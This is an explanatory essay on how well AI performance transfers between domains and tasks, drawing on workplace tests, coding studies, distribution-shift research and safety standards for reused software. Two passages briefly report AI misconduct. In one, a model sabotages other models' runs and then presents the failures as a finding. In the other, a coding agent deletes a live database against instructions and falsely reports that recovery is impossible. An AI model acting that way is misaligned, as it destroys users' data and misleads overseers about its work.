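Epoch then tested models on work it needed done. For the October 2026 round, its researchers chose 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Staff scored the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague,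 so 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one.

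A score of 65% does not mean the models saved 65% of the labour, because they may have met the easier requirements and somebody would still have to find and repair the faults. However, Epoch had dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

In November Epoch tested six models again, including two new ones. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred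 their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check itself would not have solved these problems.

Epoch is a small organization with exacting tastes, and about a dozen tasks cannot represent office work in general. Real employees also get comments on their drafts and can revise them. But the 17-point gap between two models with nearly equal benchmark results is a good reason for other employers to try a similar exercise before choosing a model.

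### Why software was different

Programmers were using language models before ChatGPT. GitHub's Copilot, which is a different product from Microsoft's office assistant, suggests code as a programmer types and went on general sale in June 2022. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues (2025) analysed randomized trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, and found that those with access to an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 6% to 46%, but it comes from developers doing their ordinary jobs.

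Adoption has since gone much further. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has risen sharply. The newsletter Latent Space called GPT-6 Astra a fully capable AI engineer after its writers tried the model on every practical task they could think of. They are enthusiasts who chose the tasks themselves, so their praise resembles the first reactions to ChatGPT, but they did test the model on the kind of work they meant to give it.

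Language models are well suited to programming partly because a programmer can run the code they write. If the code calls a nonexistent function, it usually stops with an error message, but a legal brief can cite a nonexistent case and still look finished. Automatic checks also make repeated attempts worthwhile. In 2021 OpenAI tested Codex, the model behind the first version of Copilot, on 164 short programming problems. It solved 28.8% with one try per problem. With 100 tries per problem, at least one try passed the tests for 70.2%.

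If every try had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.288, five tries would give an 82% chance. Codex did worse than that even with 100 tries because some problems were too hard for it. Still, a tool that usually failed on its first attempt could be useful wherever a computer could pick out the successes.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a similar pattern in research. Over twelve weeks, 936 AI agents wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. Most of the studies were on small language models, so that other agents could check the results by running code. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas.

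Programmers can also undo most mistakes. They normally work on a copy of the program, and their tools record each change so they can restore an earlier version. This protection depends on how a company sets up the work. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions to change nothing. The customer recovered the data, although the agent had reported that this was impossible.

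In programming, training also resembles use unusually closely. Developers train models on vast amounts of public code, including records of how programmers fixed particular faults, and then reward them for writing code that passes tests. Much paid programming consists of changing an existing project until its tests pass. Most of what matters in legal work can't be tested this way. A computer can easily check whether a cited case exists, and such a check could have saved Schwartz from his fine, but someone has to read the case to know whether it supports the argument.

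Tests catch only the faults somebody thought to test for. SWE-Bench, a widely used benchmark, consists of real problems from public software projects and accepts a solution if it passes the project's tests. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite a finding that maintainers of such projects would not have accepted half of the passing solutions. Code also has to be readable and fit the rest of the program, because someone will need to change it later.

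Private business software is harder still. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on code licensed from companies, with tasks such as calculating taxes and correcting bills. The best model, Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. With only ten tasks, a different selection could change that percentage a great deal. But the models could not have seen these programs or their solutions on the public internet, and they had to learn each company's own rules.

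The best-known contrary result is a July 2025 experiment by the research organization METR, which randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers needed to do on large projects they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Their mistake is a reason for caution about the 26 minutes a day that British civil servants reported saving, because that figure also relies on people's estimates of their own time.

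METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. Programmers from the original group now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. Many programmers declined to take part or held back certain tasks rather than do them without AI. This made it hard to find a suitable comparison group and led METR to think the real gains were probably larger.

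A model can code well and still be a poor researcher, even in AI, where much of the work is programming. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The models could write the code and run the experiments, and some used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement the human researchers had found.

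## How far does success in one domain predict success in another?

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index but scored 17 points apart on tasks from Epoch's own office work. That gap could be a quirk of Epoch's tasks, but researchers have also measured, across thousands of models, how well results in one domain predict results in another. Results in one domain can often be used to predict which of two models will do better in another, but they are much less useful for predicting how often either model will be wrong.

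### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

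Psychologists summarize a similar pattern in people's test scores with a single general factor. In AI, the equivalent is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) calculated this for 19 models on five benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40–60% in people. Krakauer also cites an earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which the figure was 66%. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found a general factor among 156 models.

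The share of variation that the first factor captures depends on which models and tests a researcher includes. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a more varied set of benchmarks, and the first factor captured about half the variation. When Krakauer split the models by release date, the factor captured 92% for eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% for four models released from September 2024 onwards, when companies had begun to train models specifically for reasoning. The later group is too small to establish that the share declined.

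Epoch AI offers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters to a buyer with an unusual task that no developer has trained for, because high scores on other tasks would be good evidence about that one only in the deep world.

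Epoch found slight evidence that skills improve together only when developers work on all of them. Several Claude models scored highest on a second, weaker factor, being good at agentic tasks but less good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had apparently not improved the other skills to the same degree.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

The best evidence for transfer comes from image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models, scoring each on new cases from the same source as its training data and on cases from a different source. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, on a scale stretched near 0% and 100%, the models usually fell close to a straight line.

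Researchers tested 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, on a new set that other researchers had gathered in the same way. A line relating the models' accuracy on the two sets accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on the new set. With satellite images taken several years after the training images, a line accounted for 98.4% of the variation, even though the researchers counted only the region where each model did worst. With wildlife photographs from cameras in new places, the figure was 88.1% for models first trained on ImageNet and 53.6% for the others.

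Old and new methods often lay on the same line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on shifted data, and longer training or more data moved a model along it. A developer who improved a model on familiar data could therefore usually expect better results on the shifted data too. However, the line predicted different accuracies on the two kinds of data, so a model could lose a good deal of accuracy on the shifted data and still match the prediction. The pattern did not hold for some data, including slides of breast tissue from a hospital outside the training set.

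### Where rankings stop agreeing

Results have been less consistent for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Bandel and colleagues (2026) that compared agents' rankings on six quite different benchmarks. The rank correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. At 0.85, one benchmark is a good guide to another, but at 0.32 the top agent on one could easily rank in the middle on the other.

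Rankings can also change within one domain. Patel and colleagues describe a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. Teams could see their scores on a public test, and the organizers then ran the agents on a hidden one. For planning tasks, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 among 20 teams, and scores averaged 11.3 points lower on the hidden test than on the public one. For carrying out tasks, the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45. Many planning teams had tied on the public test, which makes any ranking less reliable, and teams may also have tuned their agents to that test.

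Success on one test predicts success on another better when the tasks are closely similar. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of visual tasks for agents, had correlations of only 0.44 to 0.67 with three general benchmarks of knowledge and image understanding. But its spatial planning questions ranked 12 models much as a separate interactive test of physical tasks did, with a correlation of 0.895. A buyer would therefore learn more from one test that closely matches the intended use than from several well-known general ones.

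A better overall score can also hide an ability that remains weak. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tests visual perception, the models' counting accuracy stayed between 4.6% and 27.5% even as their overall accuracy rose. Someone choosing a model to count stock on shelves would learn little from its overall score.

### What training in mathematics improves

Correlations between benchmarks cannot distinguish between Epoch's two worlds, because companies usually improve their models in many domains at once. A more direct check is to train a model in one domain and test it in others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained one version of the open model Qwen3-14B to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. They trained another with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces its own solutions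 and receives a reward when the final answer is right.

| Tasks | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Programming (one benchmark) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Conversation, instructions and other tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Both versions became much better at mathematics, so a mathematics test would not have revealed that one of them had become worse at almost everything in the last row, with some scores close to zero. That version may have stopped answering in the form the tests required rather than lost the underlying knowledge, but either fault would be a problem for users.

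Reinforcement learning in one domain can affect two models differently in other domains. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train two models, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's scores rose while the other's fell. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but not its scores on every other task.

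Cheng and colleagues think reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model chooses. In their experiment, Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. On this account, a model improves on new tasks that need a strategy training has strengthened and gets worse on those that need one training has pushed aside, even though it could have solved them before. This explanation fits the mixed results, but it comes from a simplified mathematical model of how a language model reasons.

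Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training a smaller Qwen model on any of four domains raised its score on a mathematics test by about 20 points, but its scores on logic and puzzles improved mainly when it trained on those domains. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise reported that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved other skills better than imitation did, but brought only limited gains outside mathematics.

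The models in these experiments were fairly small, and leading companies train on many domains together, which should prevent some of the losses. But the experiments still rule out the simplest version of the deep world, in which any improvement in mathematics makes a model better at everything.

### The jagged frontier

People using AI at work can run into the same unevenness without noticing. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks related to developing and selling a new product, consultants who used GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced clearly better results than those without it.

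The researchers also prepared a task that looked no harder but that GPT-4 did badly. Consultants had to advise a company by combining figures in a spreadsheet with notes from interviews, and the figures alone were misleading. Those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The researchers picked this task because GPT-4 would fail, so the result doesn't show how common such tasks are. It does show that skilled professionals could not reliably tell when a task was beyond GPT-4's abilities.

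Frontier models have improved a lot since GPT-4, but their abilities are still uneven. Kelly and colleagues arranged the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam in families of four close variants. The top five models scored 96–98% on single tries, but only 86% when they had to be consistent. They scored 100% when allowed several tries, so they had the ability but didn't use it reliably. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

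Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the 86% does not estimate reliability on easy questions in general. But even 97% can be too low for work with many steps. If errors are independent, a twenty-step process that is 97% reliable at each step has about a 54% chance of finishing without a mistake.

Haznitrama and colleagues found that people and models can have trouble with different parts of the same task. They adapted a memory test in which a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens. Only 11 people took the test, and they did almost perfectly when they could see a record of their earlier moves. Some models did badly with the same record when the boxes appeared as a picture. Adding a written description of the picture raised GPT-5's score from 0.631 to 0.989 out of 1, although the picture already contained the same information. A change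 from picture to text that a person would hardly notice can evidently be a large change of domain for a model.

### From rankings to error rates

Suppose three models score 80%, 85% and 90% on a benchmark, and 50%, 55% and 60% in a clinic. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, but the best model's error rate rises from 10% to 40%. Correlation measures whether models keep their order and relative spacing, so it stays the same if every model loses 30 points. A general factor has the same limitation, because it describes how models differ from one another rather than how one model's accuracy differs between tasks.

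In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), researchers tried to predict agents' results on eight benchmarks from a selection of the tasks. As the conditions became less similar, predictions of the actual scores became much worse, but predictions of the ranking held up. Even in the hardest condition, the best selection methods ordered about 90% of agent pairs correctly.

*Data Curation Matters* (2025) points out that the straight lines in image recognition can be used to predict a model's accuracy in the target domain only if we already know where the line runs. Finding the line requires results from several models in that domain. If other hospitals have published such results for similar patients, a buyer can use them. Otherwise the buyer has to collect labelled cases from the target domain, and could then test the candidate model on them directly.

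High correlations can also come from comparing models of very different ability. One benchmark in Epoch AI's data has results for models ranging from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Companies usually choose between the latest models, which are much closer in ability, so the correlation among those models is probably lower.

Even an accurate error rate doesn't measure how much harm the errors do. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that deletes a whole branch of a project. A benchmark counts each as one failure. The same researchers also cite customer-service agents that refunded or charged more than double the correct amount.

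### When targets become rare

Knowing how two domains differ helps predict the error rate in the second. The mix of inputs, the base rate, or the link between an input and its correct answer may change. The system may also have different users or face an adversary. Some of these changes allow a simple correction to the result from the first domain.

A change in base rate is the easiest to correct for. A detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity catches 99% of targets and raises false alarms on 1% of everything else. In a test with 100 targets and 100 other cases, it gives 99 correct alarms and one false one, so 99% of its alarms are right. If instead one case in 4,000 is a target, roughly the proportion of enemy missiles to friendly flights that the Patriot faced in Iraq, then 400,000 cases include 100 targets and 399,900 others. The detector now gives 99 correct alarms and 3,999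 false ones, so only about 2.4% of its alarms are right.

In general, with sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and base rate *b*, the share of alarms that are right is

*sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)).

If only one case in 4,000 contains a target, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.975% for half its alarms to be right. Even if it raised no false alarms in testing, engineers would need about 12,000 cases without a target, compared with the 100 in the original test, to be 95% confident that its specificity was that high.

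The correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may not. A hospital archive may contain mostly advanced disease, which is easier to see than the early disease in a screening clinic. The program would then also miss a larger share of the sick patients at the clinic, and adjusting only for the base rate could not reveal this.

### When the mix of inputs changes

A system might read clear medical images correctly 95% of the time and poor ones 60% of the time. If 90% of the images in a test are clear, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. In a clinic where only half the images are clear, its accuracy is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%. Accuracy falls because more of the clinic's images are poor, even though the system reads each kind as well as before.

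This calculation is a simple case of a formula from the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*. They wanted to know when the result of an experiment in one population can be carried over to another. Their example was a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. With *s* for the source and *t* for the target, the formula is

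Pₜ(y | do(x)) = Σ Pₛ(y | do(x), z) × Pₜ(z).

Here *x* is the treatment, and "do" means that an experimenter assigns it rather than letting people choose. *y* is the outcome, and *z* is a characteristic, such as age, whose distribution differs between the two populations. The formula weights the result for each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population, and Σ means adding up the weighted results over all values of *z*. In the imaging example, *x* is using the system, *y* is a correct reading and *z* is image quality.

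The formula requires three conditions. We must know the mix of groups in the target domain. Every group in that mix must also have occurred in the source, because a test without night-time pictures gives no accuracy figure to reweight for them. Most importantly, the result within each group must be the same in both domains.

That last condition can easily fail. Suppose two thirds of the poor images in the test were slightly blurred and the system read 75% of them correctly, while the rest were very dark and it read 30% correctly. Its accuracy across all the poor images would be the 60% above. If all the clinic's poor images are very dark, the true accuracy there is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 30% = 62.5%, not 77.5%. Dim rooms were a common cause of unusable photographs in the Thai clinics that tried Google's retinal screening, so the poor images there may have been quite different from those in an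 archive.

Pearl and Bareinboim also showed that the right correction depends on why the populations differ. In their example, researchers recorded people's skill in a language instead of their age, and skill was related to the result only because it went with age. If people in the two cities had the same mix of ages but different language skills, reweighting by language skill would introduce an error into a result that needed no correction. Researchers cannot tell from the data alone why the populations differ, so they have to know something about the two cities.

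### Changed rules, users and opponents

Reweighting fails when the correct answer to the same input changes. For example, when New York banned shops from refusing cash in 2020, the correct answer to a shopkeeper asking "Can I refuse cash?" changed from yes to no. A model can also rely on a correlation that holds in the source domain by coincidence. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formally distinguishes core features, which have the same relation to the answer in both domains, from spurious features, whose relation to the answer changes.

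*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) measured how much a spurious feature can harm a text classifier. The training texts contained a cue about actors that usually appeared with one label. The study compared ordinary training with a method that looks for patterns that hold across several training sets.

| Test texts | Ordinary training | Training for stable patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Cue agrees with the correct label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
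| No cue | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Cue contradicts the correct label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

Ordinary training would look more than 14 points better on a test that resembled the training data, but it was almost 10 points worse where the link was reversed. A buyer who saw only the first result would choose the model whose performance is more fragile.

Researchers have developed methods to detect such trouble without labelled cases from the target domain. These methods estimate a model's accuracy there, for instance from how confident its answers are. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared them and found that they failed on data with strong misleading cues. On pictures without such cues, where a buyer has least to worry about, the estimates ranked models fairly well, with average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

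Different users give a system different inputs and use its output differently. In Bean and colleagues' medical study, people using language models named a relevant condition much less often than the models did alone, partly because the users left out symptoms. Testing the models on complete descriptions could not have shown which symptoms people would omit.

An adversary makes average results even less useful. In the imaging example, an opponent who could choose the pictures would always send poor ones, so accuracy would be 60% or less whatever the average in testing. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person. The program won more than 97% of its games by setting up positions that KataGo misjudged, not by playing well in the ordinary sense.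 KataGo's earlier victories came against opponents who were trying to play good Go.

### A bound on the error

Mathematicians have tried to give a guarantee that covers many of these changes at once. The best-known result is from Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. For a model *h* with two possible answers, chosen from some family of models, they proved that

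εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½d + λ.

The first two symbols are the model's error rates in the target and source domains. The divergence *d* measures how much the inputs differ between the domains, based on how often models in the family disagree with each other. Any two models have a disagreement rate in each domain, and half of *d* is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair, so it lies between 0 and 1. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the family could achieve. It is large when the correct answers follow such different rules in the two domains that no model in the family could do well in both.

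The bound is correct but rarely yields a useful number. When source and target cases can be told apart, large neural networks are so flexible that some pair of them will agree on nearly all the source cases and disagree on nearly all the target cases. John Zech and colleagues found that networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital a chest X-ray came from, so half the divergence between two hospitals would be close to 1. For a model with a 5% error rate in the first hospital, the bound would then guarantee only an error rate of no more than about 105% in the second, which is true of any model.

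Researchers can estimate the divergence between the domains from unlabelled cases, but the best joint error, λ, depends on the correct answers in the target domain. Anyone with enough of those answers to estimate λ can measure the model's error there directly.

Miller and colleagues discuss simpler bounds of the same kind, which limit the difference between two accuracies to a measure of the distance between the domains. These bounds allow for the worst case. Real models were far more regular on the particular datasets tested, where their accuracies usually lay along a line instead of scattering across the permitted area. Nobody has a general theory of when to expect a line. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) contrasts this with physics, where the same law of gravity covers a falling stone and the Moon's orbit, whereas predictions about neural networks typically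 hold only in closely related settings.

The bound is still useful as a list of things to check. Low error in the source domain and similar-looking inputs are not enough to predict success in the target domain if the correct answers there follow different rules.

### Equal scores, different models

Two models can have the same error rate in the source domain but very different error rates in the target domain. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2022) called one cause of this *underspecification*: the training data and test don't determine which of several rules a model should learn. Suppose that in the training hospitals, slides with tumours tend to have a slightly darker stain. One model may learn to recognize cell shape and another stain colour. Both do well on slides from those hospitals, but only the first will work where technicians use a different stain.

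D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The models in each set scored almost equally well on the ordinary test. The accuracy of the eye-screening models varied much more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, so the ordinary test scores could not have helped a developer choose which one to release.

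The tissue slides in Miller and colleagues' study, which did not follow the pattern, are an extreme example. Among models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained when the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model. Altering the training images more strongly to make them more varied reduced the variation but did not remove it.

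Choosing the model with the highest test score can even make performance in another domain worse. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), researchers adjusted image classifiers to do as well as possible on held-out data containing the same misleading cues as the training data. The resulting classifiers depended heavily on those cues, and when the cue was simple, such as a watermark or the brightness of the background, they used almost nothing else. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. Giving the horse more sums from the same questioner would not have exposed this.

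A developer can tell such models apart only by testing them on cases where their rules give different answers, such as tumour slides with a pale stain. Slides from one new hospital may include some. But if that hospital uses the same stain as the others, the two models will again score the same, and the developer will have no sign that one of them will fail at the next hospital.

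## What do established safety rules accept as evidence from another use?

Engineers have also put too much trust in past success with conventional software. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded less than a minute after ignition because of guidance software that had worked well on its predecessor, Ariane 4. Several industries now have rules for when a good record in one use counts as evidence for another, but the rules differ greatly in strictness. Nuclear regulators want proof that the new inputs match the old ones, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can clear a medical device because it is similar enough to an earlier one.

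### Ariane 5

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to the units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Each unit ran a routine that aligned its sensors before launch. The routine also calculated a number related to horizontal velocity. The software converted this number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number grew too large and the conversion failed.

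The designers had expected errors to come from random hardware faults, so they had arranged for a faulty unit to shut down and a backup to take over. But the backup ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data. The main computer treated this as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up.

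The alignment routine had no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the launch team could quickly restart a countdown halted in its last seconds, as they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. They had checked for conversions that might fail, found seven variables at risk, and protected four. They reasoned that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep the other three small enough. One of those three was horizontal velocity, which stayed small enough on Ariane 4's flight path but not on Ariane 5's.

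Engineers had tested the unit in harsher environmental conditions than they expected on Ariane 5, but nobody had run it through Ariane 5's countdown and flight path. The project partners had agreed to leave the flight path out of the unit's requirements. A fully realistic test would have needed a flight, but engineers could have fed the unit simulated acceleration signals while rotating it on a turntable. The board concluded that this would have exposed the fault.

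Simulations of the whole flight could also have revealed it. The project had planned to include the real units, but in 1992 it replaced them with a software model, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. The board accepted the technical reasons but saw a "definite risk" in assuming that separate tests or previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the units.

According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the agency planned to keep the guidance system after the accident, switch off the alignment routine after lift-off and test the electronics with real flight paths. Ariane 4's record was good evidence for conditions that the two rockets shared, so the accident is not an argument against reusing software. But the guidance unit's specification did not state its operating limits, so nobody could check the new flight path against them.

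### Proven in use

IEC 61508 is a general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical plant when it overheats. Engineers normally have to develop these systems by strict methods, but a "proven in use" argument lets them rely on a component's service record instead. According to a summary from the standard's publisher, reproduced on the support site of the automation company Omron, the earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or "sufficiently close". If they differ in any way, engineers must show through analysis and tests that hidden design faults are unlikely enough for the new use.

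The user also needs good records. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the minimum, which includes hours in service, a reporting system that separates dangerous failures from safe ones, a history of software versions, and evidence of the manufacturer's quality control.

The number of hours required depends on the safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4 and limits how often a safety function may fail. Suppose dangerous failures occur randomly at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is then e^(−λ*T*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, engineers need enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 5%, so *T* must be about 3/λ. For 99% confidence, it must be about 4.6/λ. The table uses the 95% figures for continuously running software from *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin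 and Littlewood, 2015).

| Level | Maximum rate of dangerous failures | Failure-free hours needed | Years for a single unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 |

A manufacturer can add up hours from many units. With 100 sensors, it could reach the first figure in about four months, but reaching the last would take more than 340 years.

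These hours count only under two further conditions. Every failure must have been detected, and the inputs in the new use must have the same distribution as before. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions must be identical, not merely similar. For example, some software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurred in the old use but occasionally occurs in the new one, the software will fail there even though it never failed before.

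*Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”* (Ladkin, 2013) gives an invented example of how easily an assessor could miss such a difference. A temperature sensor has run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure. In its old plants, extreme heat was rare and led to a shutdown, which restarted the sensor's software. The new plant reaches the same heat for a few hours every day and keeps running. The sensor also has new chips that report errors more often in such conditions. The error messages fill a small area of memory, and the sensor fails about every two weeks, although SIL 1 allows one failure in more than ten years. The new plant stayed within the sensor's specified limits but reached extreme conditions more often and for longer.

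The demand for identical inputs, taken literally, would rule out almost every proven-in-use claim. Ladkin and Littlewood consider an operating system with about 100 million logged hours and cannot see how anyone could show that its future inputs would match its past ones. The standard's "sufficiently close" is more workable, but it leaves assessors to decide which differences matter, as Ariane's engineers had to. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a specification for reused software, limits the risk by covering such claims only at SIL 1 and SIL 2.

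Nuclear regulators are stricter. Regulators from several countries have agreed on a common position on reactor software, which Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes. Under that position, a licensee must show that the functions and the range and rate of inputs are the same as in the earlier installations. Even then, past service counts only as much as a factory or site test would, and not as evidence of good design. Experience from uses unrelated to safety generally does not count.

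A language model would have trouble meeting any of these standards. Its developer may replace it within months, and the new version needs its own record. Detecting every failure is even harder. A crashed sensor stops sending readings, but a wrong answer about tax or medicine can look just like a right one, so a year without complaints may include many errors.

### Medical devices that resemble earlier ones

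Most AI medical devices reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) process. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and new technology in the device must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The FDA may ask for test results, but the process does not require a trial that follows patients forward in time.

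*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices that the FDA authorized up to 2023, 96.7% of which were cleared through the 510(k) pathway. The public summaries reported a study for 368 of the devices, about half, and only six of those studies were randomized trials. Only 18% of the summaries gave the test locations, so a hospital reading the others could not tell whether the test sites resembled its own.

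*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* puts the total at 1,357 devices and warns that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of comparisons. Suppose the FDA cleared each new device because it was at most two percentage points less sensitive than the one before. After five steps, the newest device could be ten points less sensitive than the original, even though every comparison had been fair. If nobody had tested the original on patients, the whole chain would lack evidence from patients.

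Two studies have looked for consequences in recall records. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

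Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 43 recalled devices among 903. Manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. The gap narrowed when the researchers adjusted for other differences between devices. They estimated that a typical device had a first-year recall risk of 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one, but both estimates were very uncertain. Products that combined software with hardware had a much higher risk than software alone. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a product included hardware, so their figure of 2.8 may exaggerate the effect of missing validation.

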